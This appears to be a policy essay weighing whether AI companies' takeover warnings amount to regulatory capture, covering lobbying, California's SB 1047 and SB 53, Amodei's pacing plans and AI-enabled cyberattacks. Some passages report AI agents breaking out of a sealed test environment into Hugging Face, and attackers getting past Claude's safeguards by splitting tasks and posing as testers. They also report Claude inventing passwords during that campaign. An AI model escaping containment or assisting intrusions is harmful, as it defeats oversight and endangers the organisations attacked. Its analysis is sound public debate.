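Legislators can also set the threshold in computing power, so that the law covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. A startup that builds on somebody else's model would then pay nothing. A challenger with $10 million in revenue and enough investment to train a frontier model would owe the full 20 percent, or $2 million. But if its training run costs $200 million, compliance adds only 1 percent to that cost, which is unlikely to decide whether it enters the market.

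Exemption thresholds do not help when a law imposes a duty that open developers cannot fulfill at any price. In the testimony that provoked LeCun, Amodei said that a company in control of its model can monitor how people use it, cut off a user and change what the model will do. Once the weights are public, nobody can do any of this. A law requiring developers to keep those powers would cost closed companies very little and would amount to a ban on open weights. Exempting startups would not protect them if the open models they build on come from larger developers whom the law covers. LeCun fears this outcome most, and it depends much more on what a law requires than on what compliance costs.

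In his Senate statement, Ng accepted the idea of thresholds but wanted the rules for an AI product to get stricter as it reaches more people, just as American workplace safety rules are stricter for large employers. He rejected computing power as a measure of risk, comparing it to regulating electric motors by horsepower. A small motor can go into a dangerous medical device and a large one into an ordinary car, so he would regulate the device and the car.

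His proposal would protect startups, and it makes sense for disinformation, which does more harm the further it spreads. It fits the takeover argument badly, because a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it, before it has any customers. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be in a sealed test environment when they broke into Hugging Face. Ng's comparison of AI to motors also fits badly, because a motor does nothing until someone builds it into a machine, and Bengio's argument is about systems that plan and act on their own.

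### Capture can also mean weak rules

The most direct study of the subject, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, gives the skeptics only partial support. In January and February 2024, the researchers conducted 17 interviews with mostly American experts on AI policy from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They asked the experts which outcomes would count as capture and how companies try to bring them about.

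Most of the experts feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those experts doubted it was happening. One said developers had no market to protect yet because they had not managed to turn their products into a business. That reason no longer holds, because the industry's revenue is now well above $100 billion a year. The other said regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. This is a fair point about frontier developers, but it doesn't apply to the startups Ng has in mind, which never train a frontier model.

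Wei and colleagues also counted the channels through which the experts saw companies gaining influence:

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture: funding and steering research | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting what officials learn | 9 |
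| Status: deference to technical experts and celebrated executives | 7 |
| Media capture: influence over news coverage | 7 |

The experts' examples of agenda-setting mostly counted against the charge, although warning of takeover is one way to influence what officials worry about. They described companies telling officials that regulation would mean losing a race against China, or that open source drives economic growth. Three of them said companies had pushed for rules on particular uses of AI instead of on general-purpose systems, which is what Ng recommends. An expert at a research organization described companies promoting "the builders", engineers who supposedly aren't afraid of AI because they really understand it, a description that fits LeCun and Ng at least as well as it fits Hinton.

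Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy by early 2024. Wei and colleagues call it premature to say that capture has occurred while the debate continues. They also question the sincerity of corporate figures, including LeCun, then at Meta, whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests. The researchers interviewed 17 people whom they did not choose at random, so the interviews can't establish how common any of this is. They do show that people who work on AI policy worry about kinds of capture beyond the one LeCun and Ng describe.

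Other critics also suspect the companies but want the opposite remedy. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, argued in 2023 that big technology companies were using talk of existential risk to promote their products. She and others said this talk distracted people from copyright theft and lost jobs. If she is right, fear helps the companies by distracting regulators from present harms, and the answer is to regulate those harms more.

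Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, applies the same suspicion to a plan that Amodei published in September 2026. Amodei wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing access, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He adds that an evaluator who sits among Anthropic's staff on a fifth of their pay will sooner or later apply for a job there. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks all of his proposals benefit Anthropic. Karpf wants the government to enforce rules on the industry instead of letting the industry write them.

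People who take the danger of an AI takeover seriously worry about regulatory capture too. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* welcomes Hassabis's plan for third-party testing of AI systems. But he modeled the plan on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers police themselves, and the article warns that this would make capture more likely.

### From motive to falsehood

Even if every executive who warns of a takeover did so to hurt competitors, it would not follow that a takeover is unlikely. Philosophers call judging a claim by its source instead of the reasons for it the genetic fallacy. A roofer who tells a homeowner that her roof is rotten wants the work, but the roof may still be rotten, and she can climb a ladder and check.

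A roofer's motive matters if the homeowner can't climb up to check, because she has only his word. How much she should believe him depends on whether he would say the same thing about a sound roof. Anyone can examine Bengio's four premises without trusting Bengio. But when Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was too good at finding software flaws to release, people without access had little evidence beyond the company's word. The same is true when an executive who has seen unreleased models predicts what the next one will do. Motive can also distort the evidence, because a company decides which of its experiments to publish.

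Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much an interested party's warning should count:

P(danger | warning) = P(warning | danger) × P(danger) ÷ P(warning)

Suppose, for illustration, that someone initially thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the danger is real. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, 50 would then be dangerous. Suppose also that an AI company with something to gain would issue a warning with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.7 if it were not. The company would warn in 45 of the 50 dangerous worlds and 665 of the 950 safe ones. The danger is real in 45 of those 710 worlds, or about 6 percent, so the warning barely changes the original estimate.

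A disinterested expert is harder to alarm and would warn with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not. Of the expert's 125 warnings, 30 would then come in dangerous worlds and 95 in safe ones, so the estimate rises to 24 percent. The expert warns less often than the company whether or not the danger is real, but his warning is stronger evidence because he seldom warns when there is no danger.

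| Who gives the warning | Probability of warning if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Estimate afterward, from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that would warn equally often either way | 0.7 | 0.7 | 5% |
| A company with something to gain | 0.9 | 0.7 | 6% |
| A company whose warnings cost it customers | 0.9 | 0.3 | 14% |
| A disinterested expert | 0.6 | 0.1 | 24% |
| A company that tends to hide real dangers | 0.5 | 0.7 | 4% |

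Ordinary self-interest can at most make a warning worthless as evidence, as in the table's first row. That leaves a reader with their earlier estimate of 5 percent and whatever reasons they had for it. To push the estimate below 5 percent, a skeptic would have to show that companies are more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. Companies might behave this way, since a manufacturer with a dangerous product often keeps quiet about it. But LeCun and Ng have not argued that AI companies do, and even if they did, the estimate would fall only to 4 percent on the table's figures.

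LeCun's remark about terrible marketing is a reason to give the companies' warnings more weight. If warnings frighten customers and invite regulation, a company has less reason to issue false ones. LeCun can reply that a warning may hurt sales but help with lobbying. He then needs to show that the lobbying is worth more to the company than the lost sales.

At least one damaging admission supports the skeptics. In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, explained why the company no longer published its models. He said openness would be unwise once AI became extremely powerful, but added that "the safety side is not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", according to Mollman. This is good evidence of mixed motives at OpenAI, and a reason to be wary when a company cites safety for a decision that also protects its business. But it isn't evidence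 for or against Sutskever's argument about extremely powerful AI.

In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) separate the motives for warning about AI from the question of whether the danger is real. They suspect that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk may have selfish reasons for supporting a slowdown, but think that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic.

Wei and colleagues define capture as industry influence that leads to a policy against the public interest, so successful lobbying for a rule that serves the public is not capture. Whether a licensing law serves the public depends partly on how dangerous the licensed systems are. If a takeover is a serious possibility and licensing would help prevent it, the public might reasonably accept less competition. A skeptic who calls such a law capture is therefore assuming that the danger is small or that the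 law would not reduce it, and has to defend that assumption separately.

### Warners with little to gain

Hinton answered Ng within days, writing that his decision to leave Google to speak freely about the existential threat did not fit the supposed conspiracy of big technology companies. LeCun replied that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models.

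By using the word "inadvertently," LeCun does not accuse his fellow laureates Hinton and Bengio of lying or seeking profit, so he has no grounds for discounting their warnings as he discounts Amodei's. They belong closer to the disinterested expert in the table. Ng's list might still apply to them, since their warnings have made both much better known to the public, and Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 that needs donors. But both were already among the most honored scientists in their field, and it is hard to believe that either needed speaking fees.

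A second such expert adds less evidence than the first. If Hinton and Bengio had reached their views independently, the second warning would raise the estimate from 24 to 65 percent. But they have worked in the same field for decades and know each other's arguments, so it raises the estimate much less. Other experts of similar standing, notably LeCun, disagree with them, and someone who counts Hinton's alarm as evidence has to count that disagreement too.

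LeCun's motives need the same check. When he made his accusation in 2023 he worked for Meta, which may have hoped to make its open models an operating system for AI, as Google did with Android for phones. The Decoder suggests this motive but doubts that it explains LeCun, who could have worked almost anywhere and may have been the one who persuaded Meta to be open. That is a reasonable defense of his sincerity, and Hinton and Amodei are entitled to one like it. LeCun may also be inadvertently helping companies that want no safety rules, which can quote him as easily as companies that want licensing can quote Hinton.

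If Hinton is right about the danger, keeping quiet to avoid helping lobbyists would be a poor way to protect the public. LeCun has given him good reason to read each bill closely and say which ones he opposes, but no reason to think very capable machines will be easy to control.

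## Does the lobbying record bear out the capture charge?

If LeCun and Ng are right, companies that warn of takeover should ask for rules that burden their rivals more than themselves, resist the rules that would burden them most, and get at least part of what they want. A request for regulation is weak evidence of capture on its own, since a company that honestly feared its own technology would make one too. Better evidence comes from cases where fear and self-interest would lead a company to ask for different things.

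### Altman's license

On May 16, 2023, Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. OpenAI led the field at the time, and licensing is among the strongest protections a market leader can have, because newcomers must wait for approval. Altman also said the rules should leave room for startups and open-source projects, but he was vague about where the capability threshold would be set.

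TIME reported in June 2023, however, that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 over the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. According to documents TIME obtained through freedom-of-information requests, the company argued that officials should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently "high risk", a label that brings heavy legal duties. The draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not use the label for such systems, though it gave their developers some lighter duties.

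Congress never created the licensing agency. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring developers to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead. A skeptic can fairly say that he supported licensing while it might have protected his company and dropped it once Washington lost interest. But OpenAI's only gain was a lighter European law, which it didn't need to frighten anyone to get.

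### Two California bills

Senate Bill 1047 is a better test, because companies had to take a position on a specific text. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced it in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent it from helping to cause a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage.

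If the capture charge is right, the leading closed developers should have welcomed such a bill. But Google and OpenAI opposed it, as did Meta. OpenAI argued that rules of this kind should come from the federal government. Anthropic, the company that warned most about AI, first asked for amendments that would weaken the bill, above all to stop the state from suing a developer before any harm had happened. Wiener accepted many of them, and in August Anthropic gave the bill lukewarm support, writing to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Musk backed the bill too, although it would have covered his own company, xAI.

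Ng and LeCun campaigned against the bill. Ng objected that it regulated a technology rather than its uses. LeCun argued that it would dry up the supply of open models that startups and universities depend on, and this objection had merit. Developers did not have to shut down copies outside their control, but their duty of care covered versions that other people had made cheaply from the original. Meta, for example, had no way to monitor everyone who had downloaded its Llama models.

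The bill therefore put Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, in a more awkward position than any other developer. It would have covered a startup only if the startup spent $100 million training a model or $10 million modifying one that already qualified. But it could have hurt startups indirectly if Meta had stopped giving its models away.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. The companies accused of wanting a barrier against small rivals had mostly opposed this bill, which would not have applied to those rivals. I think this episode fits the capture charge, as LeCun and Ng make it, very poorly.

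Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator. It requires large developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, and it bars them from retaliating against whistleblowers. The strictest requirements apply only to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The bill does not require audits. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before it became law.

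A revenue threshold of that size slightly favors newcomers. Anthropic may still have gained a little, because it already published much of what the law requires and some of its large competitors published less. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. These are the main American laws the warnings have helped produce, and they do not seem to have kept out any startups.

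### Money in the midterms

Campaign spending costs companies enough to show what they really want. Leading the Future, a political group that favors light national rules over differing state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By the end of that year, it reported having raised $125 million. Meta set aside about $65 million for its own groups to help state candidates friendly to the industry.

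On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards on AI. The gift was about a tenth of what Leading the Future and Meta had combined, though Public First Action also had other donors. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored his state's frontier AI law.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Transformer judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the smaller pro-safety side had done well, though AI seems to have decided few races. Anthropic's donation deserves the same suspicion as anybody else's, since it may have bought the company access to the next Congress. But most of the industry's money went toward campaigning for fewer rules, and some of it came from OpenAI's president.

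OpenAI and Anthropic have also disagreed over state legislation. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a frontier AI bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, with public reports, and let the state's attorney general sue for penalties. Some weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without any of these provisions, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. If the two companies were working together to keep out competitors, both would presumably have backed the stricter version.

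The two companies agree much more about open weights. Both have warned officials in Washington about powerful open models, and Axios points out that closed companies stand to benefit if those models get more scrutiny. OpenAI says it supports open source within a national framework but has not explained how that would work. Because the companies' warnings also serve their interests, the capture charge is harder to dismiss here than in Massachusetts.

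### The September call for a slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

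He proposed three steps. The first was to let in outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, especially China. Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Musk supported the general direction.

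The second step runs into antitrust law, which normally forbids competitors to agree on how fast to release better products. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes him saying that "for antitrust reasons" it would help if the government mediated or at least enabled the discussions. He was asking for official cover, but he did not ask Congress to abolish anything. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, notes that members of Congress had already written the antitrust bill the labs wanted, while the AI bill due for a vote that week was about who pays for electrical equipment.

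Sacks, himself a venture capitalist, answered, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." He added that METR, the nonprofit Amodei had suggested as an evaluator, was entangled with Anthropic's investors and staff. He told the companies that if they thought they should slow down, they could do so without anyone's permission.

The worry about a cartel is reasonable even if every executive is sincere. Frontier companies spend enormous sums competing with one another, and an agreement to slow down would save them all money. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was about to sell shares to the public.

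But a cartel works only if it can keep outsiders from taking its customers. Chinese developers and makers of open models would not have joined this one, and they would have used the time to catch up. A purely commercial cartel would also have little reason to give outside inspectors access badges so they could check whether its members are behaving safely. Sacks's advice to go ahead alone misses Amodei's point that a company that slows down by itself may lose.

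The federal government did very little. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium and said the companies themselves were responsible for making AI safe. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) says the warnings met political intransigence. On September 29 the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. If the September campaign was an attempt to get a law that would protect them, it failed.

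### The bill Anthropic circulated in private

The best evidence for the charge came out in October. Politico obtained a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but the companies they examined could pay them. The bill would override some state laws.

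In June, Amodei had publicly called for governments to block or reverse the release of models that "do not meet high standards of safety", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A rule that lets officials act only against an imminent disaster is much narrower. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft far weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival federal bill, and argues that the draft might make dangerous models legally harder to stop than they are today.

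Sacks attacked the draft from the opposite side. He said it classed any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model and would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

Rough arithmetic supports him. An Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that speed, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours, which cost $14 million at $2 an hour. The threshold in the California laws is ten times higher, or about $140 million. Plenty of startups can raise $14 million, while Anthropic planned to spend roughly 850 times as much on training in 2026. The draft would have covered firms that nobody considers to be at the frontier, unless a second threshold exempted small companies, as the revenue test in SB 53 does.

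The draft therefore gave some support to both theories of capture. Its low threshold could have burdened newcomers, as LeCun and Ng fear, and its limits on the government could have protected the biggest developers from strict rules, as most of the policy experts Wei and colleagues interviewed fear. Anthropic called the proposals sensible and said it had been advocating them openly since June.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates were furious and that Anthropic promised to revise the bill. So some of the people most worried about takeover helped to stop a bill from the company they are accused of fronting for, whereas Yandle's Baptists did not usually oppose the bootleggers.

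### Who would pay for Amodei's November plan?

Amodei asked for much stronger rules on November 30. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and government control over the pace of the frontier.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes rules that would require companies to assess a model when they start training it or using it internally, not just when they sell it. An agency could stop a training run or a release if a model reached a set level of capability without matching safeguards. Parekh says this comes close to requiring a license to train. Federal law would mostly set a minimum, so states could go further, and a company that obeyed federal law could still face lawsuits.

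Under the speed limit, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version and said it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

Sacks called the plan obvious regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his argument that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", whereas the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting. He is right about some parts of it, but the plan's parts would affect newcomers in very different ways:

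| Proposal | Who bears most of the burden | Effect on a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, tests and audits | Every developer the law covers | Heavier in proportion to revenue, unless the law exempts small firms |
| Evaluators inside the company | Developers with many projects and secrets | Some cost, but there is less to inspect |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next | Whoever has the best model | Time to catch up |
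| Power to stop training or release above a capability threshold | Any developer whose safeguards lag behind its model | A serious obstacle for a firm with little safety research, and possibly a ban for one that publishes its weights |

The waiting period is hard to explain as an attempt by the leading companies to hold back rivals and lock in their lead. Open models follow so closely that two or three months is a large part of the leaders' advantage. The rule would set back Anthropic and OpenAI the most because they have the strongest models to help with their research.

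Developers of open models have more to fear from the capability threshold, which could impose a duty they cannot meet however much they spend. Such a duty may be right for a sufficiently dangerous model, but Congress should not leave it to closed-model companies to write the standard.

Sacks's objection about small custom models is weaker. The plan concerns developers at the frontier, and a business that adapts a small model to read its invoices is far from the frontier. He could reply that thresholds gradually fall, and the October draft is an example. VandeHei and Allen add that some safety advocates worry about small models that people can download and alter.

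Erick Erickson's Patriot Post column, which he says Anthropic's own Claude wrote almost entirely, argues that large companies prefer audits to liability because the cost of an audit is fixed, while damages grow with the harm a product does. It also complains that Amodei's September essay did not mention liability. But in June, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) had already proposed that obeying a federal law should not make a company immune from suits under state law. Amodei repeated the point in November.

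*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan has so far met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants development to stop altogether and finds the 14-day wait almost too weak to describe. OpenAI published an essay the same day that called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but Parekh notes that it gave government no role in enforcing them.

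Investors did not seem alarmed either. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent that morning. Investors may have expected the plan to protect the company, or just been relieved that the wait was only two weeks.

### What the rest of the industry says

Most leaders of the largest technology companies have played down fears of AI. These companies have the most to protect and the biggest lobbying budgets, so they ought to use fear the most if it were a good way to win favorable laws. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. In June 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told WIRED that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. Jeff Bezos of Amazon considered fears of a takeover overhyped, and Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. When an interviewer asked Tim Cook of Apple about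 extinction, he called for regulation without answering the question.

By the end of 2024, Musk was the only person running one of the largest technology companies who openly said that AI might wipe out humanity. Altman, who in 2015 had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, had become much more optimistic while OpenAI was building a business worth protecting. These public statements give little support to the idea of a Big Tech campaign of fear, though executives may tell senators something different.

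Anthropic is the clear exception. The Financial Times counted words in the official statements, social media posts and articles that Anthropic, OpenAI and their chief executives published in 2026. It found that 5 in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). The count doesn't separate takeover from other risks, and a company may write about regulation in order to object to it. Still, a gap of about eight to one is too large to attribute to vocabulary.

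This talk has not obviously helped AI companies in Washington. If it was a plan to win favors by frightening officials, it should have produced more of them by now. Some critics blamed the talk for the June order that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and coming to see them as a political liability.

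*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examines the arguments that companies use. The researchers listed 27 ways in which companies or officials can bend regulation toward the industry, from lobbying and private meetings to ignoring existing laws, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Members of their own circle had collected 25 of these. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, between October 2023 and March 2025.

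The researchers found 249 instances of influence, with at least one in all but 11 of the articles. Half the articles (49) also contained an argument that served to justify the influence. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 percent of articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15 percent, followed by appeals to national interest and competitiveness. The researchers sorted the arguments into 11 recurring types, none of which was the fear that AI might escape human control.

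That result should not carry too much weight. Two people read each article separately before discussing it, and their initial selections matched exactly in only 21 cases and did not overlap at all in 35. The list of capture methods includes playing down AI's harms but not exaggerating them, although "hyping technologies" might cover some cases. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, and the last of their articles appeared well before Amodei's 2026 campaign. Their study does show that, in ordinary news coverage, companies seeking to influence AI law mostly argue for less of it.

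### The accusers' own interests

Companies that complain of capture have interests too. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 to persuade him to stop talking about the dangers of AI, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like his would harm the world. He brought LeCun and other Facebook researchers to help. Ten years later Meta opposed SB 1047, and it then funded its own campaign groups. One would expect this of a company that wants to escape regulation, whatever LeCun's personal reasons for agreeing with it.

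Nvidia, which organized the July letter defending open weights, sells chips to nearly everybody who trains a model. It has lobbied against American limits on selling them to China, limits that Amodei wants to keep. A general slowdown would also hurt its sales. Parekh points out that in September Amodei suggested a cap on the computing power used for research, which would have directly reduced demand for chips, and that he now prefers thresholds based on capability. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups and helps fund Leading the Future.

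The closest thing to a successful case of the capture LeCun describes may involve an open developer. While the EU was finishing the AI Act in late 2023, the French company Mistral, known for its open-weight models, lobbied against binding rules on general-purpose AI. Birhane and colleagues mention that Cédric O, France's former minister for digital affairs, became a Mistral shareholder and adviser. France, Germany and Italy pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules.

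They got only part of what they wanted. The final Act put its heaviest duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and excused open models below that threshold from some of the paperwork required of closed ones. A company had lobbied with a former minister on its side, and the law was easier on its kind of product than on its competitors'. Anyone applying Ng's standard of suspicion evenly would have to call that capture.

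The exemption has a decent public-interest defense, since small open models help researchers and probably do little harm. Opponents of regulation can also defend the veto of SB 1047 and Trump's order to curtail state AI laws as serving the public interest. Both are larger victories than any won by the companies that warn of takeover.

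## How seriously do they take misuse, and does the evidence support them?

Ng opposes licenses and computing thresholds, but he wants governments to regulate AI. He and LeCun both rank everyday harmful uses of AI, such as disinformation or an unsafe medical tool, above takeover. But they also think people exaggerate catastrophic misuse, in which somebody uses AI to cripple a country's infrastructure or make a biological weapon. Popular accounts often present the two as worried about misuse instead of takeover, which is true only of everyday misuse.

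In his Senate statement of December 2023, Ng took some harms from AI seriously and doubted others. He asked for safe medical devices and self-driving cars, loan software that does not discriminate, and protection from foreign disinformation on social media. He also wondered whether chatbots that play a boyfriend or girlfriend were manipulating people for profit. But he listed cyberattacks and bioweapons alongside extinction as "hypothesized" harms, under a title that called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped".

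LeCun says less about everyday misuse and is at least as dismissive of catastrophic misuse. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024, he argued that a chatbot gives someone trying to make a bioweapon little that they couldn't get from a search engine and a library.

Ng's concern about companion chatbots has held up well. Ten months after he raised it, a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its chatbots. Catastrophic misuse is harder to judge, because the danger can be real for years before it causes any deaths.

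### Ng's rule: regulate the application

Ng wants governments to regulate applications of AI but not the technology itself. He uses "technology" to mean a trained model in a company's data center that no customer can use yet, and he calls such a model "essentially a piece of math". The model becomes an application when engineers turn it into a product with a purpose, such as diagnosing disease.

He makes this point with his comparison to electric motors. A safety rule is much easier to write for blenders than for motors in general, because everyone knows what a blender should do and how it might hurt somebody. Similarly, regulators can say that they want medical software to improve care and do not want its seller to make false claims.

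Ng wants the rules to get stricter as a product reaches more people, so he would demand the most openness from large platforms. He wants agencies, academics and journalists to be able to get data from them, partly because a company may not know what harm it is doing. He writes that YouTube tuned its recommendations for years to keep people watching, and that even its own employees were not broadly aware that this spread hateful content.

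The rule works well for a product with one main purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single main purpose. The same chatbot can explain a rash, draft a will and write a computer program, and a regulator would have to decide whether it is a medical device, a legal service or a programming tool. Some harmful uses, such as a gang using a model to break into a bank, never become products that anyone would sell or submit for approval.

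Ng could reply that hacking is already a crime, and that a popular chatbot is an application with enough reach to fall under his strictest rules. On biology, he could point out that his statement supports regulating biological products and weapons, and calls for rules that "choke off paths" to a bioweapon. Requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA would do that without regulating AI.

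This is a good answer for biology, where an attacker needs materials and a laboratory. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because a hacker needs little more than a computer and may live in a country that will not prosecute.

Reach is also a poor guide to catastrophic misuse, because attackers don't spread themselves evenly across products. They look for the capable tool with the weakest safeguards, and it may have very few users. Ng's rule would seem to hold if attackers were spread evenly. If one user in a million wanted to commit a serious attack, a service with 100 million users would have about 100 of these people, and a service with 100 users would almost certainly have none.

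Governments do regulate some motor equipment by technical thresholds. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls, restricts certain electronic motor drives that run at 600 hertz or more because they can spin the centrifuges that enrich uranium. These drives also have harmless industrial uses, but a threshold can still make sense if it identifies equipment that matters a great deal for one catastrophic purpose. Ng would have a stronger argument if he claimed only that computing power is a poor way to identify dangerous models, since it doesn't show whether a model is good at virology.

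### Cyberattacks: what they predicted

In his Senate statement, Ng argued that if AI makes flaws in software easier to expose, "the advantage lies with the defender". A software maker that finds a flaw can fix it for every customer, while an attacker needs a flaw that nobody has fixed. Ng's evidence was open-source software, some of which is very secure because anyone can look for flaws and developers patch them quickly. He made one exception for a hostile state, which might use advanced AI against a regional bank with no comparable defense, though he expected investment in AI defenses to help.

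LeCun made his best-known comment on misuse in November 2025, just after Anthropic published a report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about hackers who it believed were working for the Chinese state. The hackers used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few. They got around Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces and pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defenses. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions.

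US Senator Chris Murphy shared the news on X and called for urgent regulation. LeCun told him he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", who were scaring everyone with "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

There were reasons to be skeptical of the report. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let others check its account, and Anthropic admitted that Claude had sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. But LeCun's claim that Anthropic's motive was to hurt its competitors fits poorly with the facts. The hackers had used Anthropic's own closed model, so a ban on open models would not have stopped them, and the report embarrassed Anthropic.

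### Cyberattacks: what happened in 2026

Defenders seemed to be ahead at first. Software makers issued patches at record rates in the summer of 2026, and by late September nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). On November 3 Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that AI was enabling people to find and fix flaws "faster than ever". The developers of Linux, the open-source operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Ng had predicted this. Yet in the same speech, covered in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), Horne said Britain might soon see more cyber incidents than ever before.

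Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes how they work. Attackers take software that security professionals wrote to test their clients' networks, and connect it to a cheap open model or to illegally resold access to a closed one. The resulting agents search a target exhaustively, learn from each failure and cost little to run. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission.

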